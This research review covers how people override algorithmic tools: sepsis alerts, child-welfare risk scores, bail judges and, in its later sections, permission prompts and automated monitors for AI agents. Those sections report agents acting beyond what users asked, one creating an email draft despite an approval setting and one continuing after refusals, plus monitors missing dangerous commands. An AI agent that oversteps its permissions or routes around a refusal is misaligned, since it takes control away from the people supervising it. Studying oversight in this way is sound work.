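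Evidence from before-and-after studies is weaker. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reviewed 22 studies of emergency-department alerts, and only one was a randomised trial. Honeyford and colleagues examined deaths among 607,980 patients with serious infections in three British trusts before and after each introduced a sepsis screening tool. Deaths fell in all three, but after the researchers accounted for earlier trends and differences between patients, only one trust still had a significant overall reduction, with 14% lower odds of death.

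In the other two trusts, the tool was linked to lower mortality only among older patients. One of those two used a paper form, which suggests that some of the benefit may come from checking patients for sepsis systematically, even without a digital alert. The alert at the trust with the overall reduction included blood test results as well as vital signs, which may have made it more useful. However, deaths there had been rising beforehand, so the trusts are hard to compare.

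What staff do after an alert may matter as much as the alert itself. Gallo and colleagues, in a study covered by the same review as the trial by Scott and colleagues, used regression discontinuity to examine an alert for deteriorating patients. A score above the threshold led to a short meeting between the nurse and the doctor. At the threshold, this was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point drop in the share of patients who later needed a higher level of care. The study measured the combined effect of the alert and the meeting, so the meeting could account for much of it.

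### Pop-ups, icons and who gets the alert

The trials and before-and-after studies above mainly measure the effect of having an alert at all, so they give little direct evidence on whether an interruptive display works better than a passive one.

Clinicians eventually responded to 89% of TREWS's passive icons, while Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6–45% for other alerts. The passive design may not explain the difference. TREWS was also more accurate than many of the other systems, and its developers trained staff and sent weekly emails about how they were using it, any of which could have increased the response rate. The studies also covered different kinds of alert and did not all count responses in the same way.

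Clinicians see a passive alert only if they are looking at the screen. Henry and colleagues suggest that emergency-department clinicians responded more often partly because they use the electronic record more consistently. Honeyford and colleagues interviewed 22 British hospital staff, some of whom wanted alerts on portable devices so that they could receive them while moving around the hospital. But two of the three hospitals in that part of the study had deliberately limited the number of interruptive alerts.

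A hospital could use both kinds of alert and interrupt people only when treatment is late. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (Leisman and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach for a year at one hospital. Clinicians first saw an advisory in the record. If they agreed that sepsis was likely, the software checked whether the patient had received the recommended care. It paged clinicians about steps that were still missing in alternating weeks and sent no reminders in the other weeks. Of the 3,269 patients enrolled, 1,377 were at risk of missing a step and entered the main analysis.

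The reminders improved adherence to the recommended care, but Medicom's *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care* reports no sign that they reduced deaths. Since clinicians in both groups had seen the first advisory, the trial measured the effect of adding a second, interruptive message. The reminders went only to clinicians who already suspected sepsis, so the trial does not show how clinicians would respond to pages about every possible case. Because the reminders ran in alternating weeks, staff could also have learned when to expect them.

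*Pragmatic, multicentre, factorial, randomised controlled trial of sepsis electronic prompting*, by Brodie, Sharma and colleagues, is the protocol for the SEPTIC trial. The trial assigns patients to one of four groups, in which the alert goes to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. This design can show whether alerting either one helps, and whether alerting both helps more. A nurse might notice the alert sooner than the prescriber, for example, but lose that time trying to reach a doctor.

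The emergency-department part of SEPTIC enrolled 25,668 patients at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals and finished in July 2024, according to BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*. A separate inpatient part is listed with 12,284 more. The researchers do not appear to have published results from either part yet. Nurses and prescribers each see their alert when they open the patient's chart, so the results should help hospitals decide whom to alert, but not whether to use a pop-up or an icon.

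## Whether overrides correct the tool's mistakes

A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert often learns within hours whether the patient is getting worse. Judges and hotline workers rarely get such quick feedback, and nobody can observe what would have happened after the opposite decision. Researchers have therefore looked for situations where they can tell whether people override the right cases. A software fault in Allegheny County created one by showing hotline workers wrong scores.

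### Wrong scores on the screen

During the Allegheny tool's first year and a half, some database queries returned zero when the county's records held a different value. For example, a family with three earlier referrals could count as having none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions with both the displayed score and the score recalculated later.

If workers had followed only the display, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike. The table shows what happened to reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15.

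| Displayed score of 11–15 | Screened in | Agency opened a case after investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than 50% |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Workers were about twice as likely to screen in a report if its displayed score was too low. Investigators, who never saw the score, were then more than three times as likely to open a case for the family, which suggests the workers had good reasons for concern. Across the whole scale, workers' decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one. They screened in about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the reports whose correct scores were that low.

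Workers were also about equally likely to screen in reports that should have had the "mandatory" label, whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. When the label appeared by mistake, workers overrode it 43% of the time, compared with 34% for all reports that displayed it. They were worse at spotting moderate scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they screened in these reports about as often as reports that correctly received the same score.

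### Why the workers did so well

The fault did not affect families at random, because a zero can hide a lot about a family with a long history but changes nothing for a family with no records. Reports that were scored too low may therefore have been more worrying in ways that even the correct score did not capture.

In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals that should have displayed the same score, using 23,626 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. They adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of a screen-in were about 70% higher than when it was correct, which is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 63%. Workers who followed the display would have screened in fewer of these referrals, not more. After an investigation, the odds that the agency would offer services or reopen an old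 case were almost three times as high. Workers had evidently noticed real risk, although part of it was probably extra risk that the model would have missed even without the fault.

The follow-up has much less evidence about scores that were too high. The fault mostly hid risk, as the researchers' counts for the 10,946 referrals after the tool's introduction show:

- The displayed score was too low in 53% of referrals, too high in 24% and correct in the rest.
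- Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had the mandatory label, 1,958 did not display it.
- Only 41 referrals displayed the label by mistake.

For those 41 referrals, the odds of a screen-in were about 2.4 times as high as for comparable referrals without the label, and investigations were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The increase did not meet the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance (p = 0.02, against a limit of 0.01), but it may be a sign of automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier finding that workers overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general. Workers may have been suspicious of the wrong labels and still investigated some families they would otherwise have left alone.

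Workers could correct so many low scores mainly because they had the caller's account and could open the records that the software had misread. If a query wrongly returned zero earlier referrals, the worker could still see those referrals in the file. Many workers had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff might not do as well.

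Most of the errors were also small. Only 10% of scores were wrong by more than five points, so workers seldom had to reject a score completely. A report that showed a 14 instead of a 16 still looked fairly serious. Large errors might have been easy to notice because a very low score would look odd next to a thick file.

The display gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation could have exposed the fault by showing a zero where a worker expected a long history. But workers might also have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the records.

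The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard because some used information that changed after the original decision, such as which adult the staff had identified as the perpetrator. If investigations led to some of those changes, the recalculated scores would match workers' decisions partly because the decisions had affected the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores.

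A more basic limitation is that the "correct" score was still only the model's estimate. Workers who noticed the missing referrals were recovering information the model was supposed to use. Their success shows that people can catch a malfunction, but not that they can improve on a tool that is working as designed.

### Judges who override a working tool

Angelova and colleagues studied that harder task in the mid-Atlantic bail court, using differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

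Suppose three judges hear cases with risk scores at or below a certain level:

| Judge | Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% |
| B | 90% | 14% |
| C | 95% | 15% |

Misconduct rises by one percentage point for every five-point increase in the release rate. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% if the tool released everyone in the group. An estimate based only on the defendants these judges released would be about 14%, which would make the tool look too good because the judges had already detained some of the riskiest people.

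Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the tool at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. This makes it less likely that some judges did worse because they focused on the kind of misconduct they considered most serious.

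The better judges were far less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. They were not noticeably more experienced or more lenient, and their politics and demographics were similar.

Better and worse judges overrode the tool in similar cases, so Angelova and colleagues suspected that their results differed because of private information, meaning facts that a judge has but the tool does not use. To test this, they built a second algorithm that imitated the judges without this information, predicting their release decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever else they considered seems to have helped. The other judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by applying their usual approach to the recorded facts and ignoring everything else.

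The researchers found several ways in which the weaker judges seemed to go wrong:

- They gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers sometimes note in the report.
- They set money bail more often, and their results were worse among defendants released on it. The researchers suggest that this let some high-risk people out and kept some low-risk people in. The better judges more often ordered treatment for addiction or counselling for mental health problems.
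- They overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct.

In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to set money bail. The better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

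The estimate that most judges do worse than the tool is better supported than this explanation of why a few do better. The court has about 60 judges, so the better group contains only about six people, and they could differ from their colleagues for many reasons. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive. The survey also relies on judges' own descriptions of how they decide, which may differ from what they do in court.

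### Three trials of access to a score

Such comparisons depend on assumptions about unobserved outcomes. Randomised trials can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring whether people are better off when staff have a score. Three child-welfare agencies have hosted such trials, and their results look rather different at first.

| | Large Colorado county | Northampton County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
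| Who used the score | Teams of about five | Supervisors | Teams |
| Stage | Deciding whether to investigate | Investigation | Deciding whether to investigate |
| Response to high-risk cases | No overall rise in investigations | More foster-care placements and services | Slightly more screen-ins |
| Later outcomes | Fewer hospital admissions for injuries | Fewer new reports of maltreatment | Too little data to tell |

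**The large Colorado county** has the most detailed results. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries and drug-related visits, into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The 21% fall in injury admissions amounts to about 3 fewer admissions per 100 children, from a starting point of 17. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), so the index is slightly firmer evidence of a benefit.

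Teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated high-scoring children about as often with the tool as without it, and the total number of investigations did not rise. Among children whom teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had access to the score. The agency did not investigate these children, so teams with access were probably better at recognising who could safely be left alone. The difference in harm is only marginally significant, but other evidence also suggests that teams with access chose better. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children whom those teams screened in, compared with 6% for teams without access.

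The most direct evidence about overrides comes from children with a score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams worked without the tool, but only about 0.1 above it when teams had the tool (p = 0.07 for the difference). The county attached no recommendation to a 20, so these decisions were not strictly overrides, but they suggest that seeing a high score helped teams decide when they could safely depart from it.

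The score may have helped by saving teams the work of piecing together a family's history. The model did not use the new allegation, which was the part the team knew most about. When teams had access to the score, their notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention family structure, such as siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to mention timing, such as whether a concern was new. The benefits were largest in complicated cases, such as those teams discussed for at least 15 minutes.

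Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that the display worked partly by reminding workers to think about family history, whatever number it showed. But opening the tool apparently did not change outcomes by itself. For 11% of the children in the access group, workers tried to look up a score but the software did not return one, and those children's outcomes were similar to those of children in the group without access.

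The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how well a rule of investigating the highest-scoring 30% of children could have done, using families without access:

- If the rule and the team agreed, they used what actually happened to the child.
- If only the team would have investigated, they assumed the child would have done just as well without a visit.
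- If only the rule would have investigated, they reduced the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit of a visit, and tried a range of values.

The second assumption favours the algorithm, since a visit probably protected some of those children. Even so, teams with access did slightly better than the rule under any realistic estimate of a visit's benefit. The difference was not statistically significant, so the comparison does not prove that the teams were better, but it gives no reason to automate the decision.

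In Northampton County, where Baron and colleagues ran their trial for 14 months, supervisors responded to high scores more directly than the Colorado teams did. One reason may be that they make decisions during investigations, while the Colorado teams screen hotline calls. A hotline team can only decide whether someone should visit, and a family with a high score may have had a visit recently. In the large Colorado county, the agency had already investigated, within the previous year, 30% of the children with the highest score. Supervisors have more ways to act on a high score during an investigation.

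New maltreatment reports fell in Northampton, which suggests that the extra attention protected children. But a drop in reports is weaker evidence than a drop in injuries would be, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report. The Colorado trial found no significant effect on removals, but this does not contradict the Northampton result, because the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting even a 15% change.

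In Douglas County, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that access to the risk score slightly shortened team discussions and changed some investigation decisions, as Grimon and Mills report. The trial could not show whether children were safer, because the pandemic disrupted it and the county assigned access by team and day, not by family. A family's first report could therefore be reviewed without the score and its next report with it. If half of the teams had access, a family with three reports would have a one-in-eight chance of having all of them reviewed without the score. This makes any lasting effect on families hard to detect. In the large Colorado county, by contrast, a family kept its original assignment whenever someone reported it again.

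Staff in the large Colorado county could also decide whether to look at the score. Their notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. The main results average over every family in the access group, including those whose score nobody checked, so the effect of using the tool was probably larger. Grimon and Mills estimate the effect of use at 0.07 standard deviations on the harm index, compared with 0.05 for access.

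In the recordings from Douglas County, workers mostly looked for faults in scores they disagreed with, so consulting a score need not change a decision. But the large Colorado trial also shows why counting how often scores change workers' minds can miss a benefit. A team could read out a high score, screen the child out anyway and still have made a better decision because the score led it to look more closely at the new allegation.

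### Two baselines for race in Allegheny

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny's workers, who had the tool, with those of a hypothetical office that always followed its recommendations. They concluded that the workers reduced the racial disparities the tool alone would have produced. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and concluded that it reduced the disparities. The two findings can both be true because they use different baselines.

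The 2022 follow-up by De-Arteaga and colleagues includes all three situations. The last row is calculated as if the tool screened in the highest-scoring referrals until it reached the workers' overall screen-in rate.

| Who decides | Referrals with a Black child screened in | Other referrals screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
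| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The tool and the workers produce racial gaps in investigations for different reasons. Decisions based on the score alone would lead to more investigations of Black children because more of them have high scores. Workers screen in Black children more often than other children with the same score. A worker who closes a high-scoring report about a Black child narrows the gap that the tool alone would produce. The gap that workers would produce without the tool also narrows when a high score leads them to investigate a white family they would otherwise not have visited. An office can therefore have a smaller gap when workers use the tool than it would with either the tool or the workers alone.

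Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to 2019 and found that the racial gap in screening decisions narrowed after the tool was introduced. Before then, workers screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, a fall of 31%. Among referrals with the highest scores, which usually default to an investigation, the gap fell by 6 points. The researchers think this default caused much of the change.

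The follow-up by De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, but found no change in the gap. It used less than a third as many referrals and stopped at the end of 2017, so it could easily have missed a change of three points. The software fault may also have weakened the effect in those years by hiding most of the mandatory labels. The fault cannot fully explain the result, because Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived, while the fault was still present, and later rebounded. The reduction among high-risk referrals seems to have lasted longer.

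An office could narrow the racial gap without improving its decisions, by investigating white families needlessly or ignoring danger to Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also measured outcomes, counting a screened-out referral as a missed case if a child went into foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The rate of investigations in which the agency confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

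These improvements are encouraging, but they are measured by the agency's own later decisions. Foster care is also a poor measure of a needless investigation, because a visit can help a family without leading to a removal. By that measure, needless investigations became more common among the highest-risk referrals, as one would expect when more of them default to a screen-in. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county. Any other change that affected Black and white families differently at about the same time could also distort a before-and-after comparison. To check for this in their analysis of removals, the researchers used a control group of reports that the agency must investigate by law. The racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 points relative to that group, although the estimate is only marginally significant.

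Grimon and Mills found a similar pattern in Colorado. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, and access to the score seemed to remove most of that difference. These results are tentative because the trial included only 170 Black children. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

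### When overriding helps

Overrides help when the person has relevant information that the tool lacks and gives it the right weight. Allegheny's workers had the records that the software had misread, and Colorado's teams had the new allegation. The better bail judges seem to have used facts about a defendant's health and finances well.

That information often has to be strong to justify an override. Suppose a team in the large Colorado county investigates whenever the chance of removal is at least 14%, and a child has a score of 20, which means a 48% chance. New information changes the odds of removal like this:

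odds after the information = odds before × (how common the information is among children who are later removed ÷ how common it is among those who stay at home)

A 48% chance means odds of 0.92, and a 14% chance means odds of 0.16. To bring the risk below the team's limit, a reassuring fact would therefore have to be almost six times as common among children who stay at home as among those who are removed. News that the parent behind most of the family's record has moved out for good might be that informative, but a polite manner on the phone probably would not be.

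The same formula explains two of the mistakes that people make. One is changing the estimate because of a fact that is equally common among defendants who behave well and those who do not, which may be nearly true of an out-of-state address. The other is counting a fact again after the model has already used it. A judge who sees a high score and then detains the defendant because of a long record may be counting that record twice.

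How much useful information people have also depends on the job. Bail judges have little beyond a short report, and the law requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which their tool already predicts. That leaves them little room to improve on it. Hotline teams have the caller's story, and they have to judge whether a visit would help, which their tool does not predict. A child at high risk of removal may gain little from another investigation a month after the last one.

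Access to private information is not enough, though. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic court received the same kind of report, and most still did worse than the tool. People also need a way to learn which facts matter. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that before Allegheny had its tool, call screeners did not normally find out what happened to families after a recommendation, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as what a defendant can afford to pay. Nobody appears to have tested whether such training would help weaker judges improve.

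## What people approve when AI agents ask permission

People who supervise AI agents make the same kind of choice as bail judges and hotline staff. The agent in effect recommends each action it proposes, so refusing one is equivalent to an override. These supervisors choose far more often, though, and a programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. Researchers can test whether people refuse the right actions by mixing harmful or unwanted ones with routine ones.

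### What a permission prompt shows

An AI agent combines a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, with tools that let it act, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a flight ticket. The agent chooses a reservation tool, looks up the user's name and date of birth, enters the card details and makes the booking.

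A permission prompt stops the agent before one of these steps until the user answers. In Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, the manual setting prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A prompt typically shows the command or proposed file change, with options to approve or refuse it. It often includes no score, band or other estimate of the harm the action could do, so users have to judge the potential harm themselves.

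Phone apps also ask for permission, for example to use the camera. Wu and colleagues point out that this works because an app needs only a few permissions, whereas an agent may need several pieces of information for a single request.

Some agents ask much more often than others. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The usual alternative was to have an AI model review the agent's actions, and users could see or control little of that review. Anthropic's Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the researchers had chosen the "Needs approval" setting. A ChatGPT mode that controls a remote browser gave them no way to set permissions. A user who answers many prompts may therefore still not control everything an agent does.

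### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

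If most commands are safe, even a careful user will approve nearly all of them. Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't show whether people refuse the right actions. If 30 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions, a user who refuses exactly those 30 and one who refuses 30 at random both have an approval rate of 97%.

The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This should lower the approval rate if users switch off prompts for routine commands, leaving riskier ones, or if the least careful users switch off all their prompts, leaving more careful users. A rate of 97% among the remaining prompts is therefore a little more worrying than it first appears,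 but it doesn't show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

As users gain experience, they automatically approve more of the agent's actions but also interrupt it more often, according to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

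For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. More than three-quarters said they checked requests more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra system privileges. People who quickly approve routine requests may therefore still pay attention to risky ones. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and people may overestimate how carefully they read.

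Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. It takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but refusing a command stops a specific action, while rejecting a plan can be a way to revise it. To reject a plan, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. A programmer who likes a plan but wants one more test would choose this option.

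A plan also contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and rejects any plan that contains at least one such step. If the objections are independent, then for a plan with n steps:

share of plans rejected = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

For plans with 16 steps, this comes to 39%. Real plans vary in length, and their steps are not independent, but the example shows that a user could reject plans far more often than commands while applying the same standard to both.

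### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's article also describes an experiment that measures attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because the researchers had changed only the text.

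The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The rest of this table is calculated from the counts Anthropic reports.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

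The automated check missed 116 commands, and adding the testers' review would have stopped only six of them. If the testers had caught these commands at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16. They mostly caught commands that the check also caught. A human reviewer adds more protection when the person and the software make different mistakes.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Studies of alert fatigue in hospitals rarely make such a direct comparison. The automated check performed equally well throughout, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise. However, Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

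The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often the automated check blocked them in this experiment. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, like ordinary users, then their 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous ones shows some ability to recognise danger, though not much. In Anthropic's earlier post, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, which suggests that it doesn't catch dangerous commands simply by blocking almost everything.

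Testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, or less careful because they had no project of their own to protect.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check as the default. The change took effect on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The company also promotes the check as a way to let agents work longer without interruption, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. Willison also wants more independent confirmation that the check can stop attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

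According to the earlier post, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people are that careful, at least in a long session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

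Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm, the flagged sessions were not a random sample, and users may approve actions manually because their work is riskier.

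### Rules that people write in advance

Users could avoid some prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this idea on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and other errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested.

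One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. People in the last group set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They could allow each kind of action, have the assistant ask first, or forbid it.

| | Approval case by case | Automated review | Own rules |
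|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved case by case (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 15 points less than people with automated review, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

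The rules gave little protection because most left the decision open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones. They could not have known this when they wrote the rules, so choosing "ask" was understandable.

Approval of overreach was higher when participants had written rules (last row of the table), but Yan does not read this as a causal effect, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Someone who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, and would probably have refused them. The remaining prompts went to people who were more open to such actions, which would raise the approval rate even if writing rules had changed nobody's mind.

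Counting every overreaching action avoids this problem. In the group with rules, 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60%) went ahead, 133 because the participant approved them and 15 because a rule allowed them. Under case-by-case approval, 40% went ahead. People with rules therefore let a larger share through, but the experiment cannot show why, because the groups differed in when they made decisions and how many prompts they saw, and Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

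Automated review made the prompts more relevant, but people did not refuse more often. Overreaching actions were 7 of the 10 prompts under automated review, compared with 7 of 18 under case-by-case approval, yet people approved a similar share of them. Few hospital alerts are right 70% of the time. Participants also had some reason to be suspicious of the prompts, because the instructions had told them the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of.

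Approving an action outside the assigned task isn't always a mistake, since some people may want the insurance. Under case-by-case approval, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. But some approvals contradicted people's earlier statements. In the group with rules, the assistant asked permission for 56 overreaching actions of a kind that the participant had said it should never take on its own initiative, and participants approved 24 of them.

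Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching actions when every action needed their approval, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and participants saw only 18 of them. Supervising the assistant was their whole task, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. Any of these differences could have helped Yan's participants catch more, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show which one mattered.

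### Showing what an action would complete

A permission prompt may describe an action clearly and still leave out what the user needs to know. For example, a user may let an agent send an accountant yearly totals but not individual payments. Whether a file is safe to send then depends on what the agent put in it earlier, but an ordinary prompt shows only the next step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a display that connects the next action with earlier ones. The display quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action and describes the combined effect in one statement, with links to the steps that support it. The statement leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the instruction.

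Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Two of the displays gave the same facts, one of them as a plain log, which allows a comparison between two ways of organising the evidence.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
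| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more), but with only 20 people per display, that drop could be due to chance. People decided somewhat faster with the consequence display than with the log. Of the unsafe requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 out of 30 with each display.

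The benefits would be smaller in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the display organised around consequences would prevent about three more unsafe approvals than the short description. Users would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend roughly twice as long on their decisions. That could be worthwhile if an unsafe action would leak confidential records, but not if the user could easily undo it. People might also pay less attention after seeing hundreds of harmless requests.

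The volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequences. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software behind the display detected 107 of 120 unsafe actions, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A statement that left out the problem could falsely reassure a user, which would be a new source of automation bias. Hossain and colleagues say a future study should test whether people notice incorrect or incomplete statements.

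### What practitioners want to see

Of the programmers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 58% also wanted a lasting record of what an agent had done, which was the most popular request. Finer control over what the agent could do or reach came second, at 56%, and 46% wanted to see which files and other resources it had used. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been. Another wanted clearer risk levels, which would make permission prompts more like the risk scores that courts and hotlines use.

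Showing people more information may not make their decisions more careful. Among the same practitioners, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest making important actions easier to find instead of just showing more. They also suggest that prompts show whether the user can undo an action, because practitioners worried less about deleting a file they could restore than about a permanent change.

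Some practitioners were unsure what a refusal achieved. One had refused several requests from a programming agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The agent may have found an acceptable alternative, but the programmer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

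They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. Software that learns from past decisions could make this mistake. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted people's data-sharing choices with 85% accuracy, using 205 participants' answers to invented scenarios. If developers trained such a model on approvals from the end of a long working session, it could learn to approve actions that tired users had failed to check.

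## Designing and testing a human checkpoint for an AI agent

A human checkpoint is a point at which an AI agent must wait for a person to approve, change or refuse its action. The permission prompts that programmers click through are one example. Research on risk scores can help improve the design of checkpoints, but only where supervising an agent resembles screening reports or setting bail.

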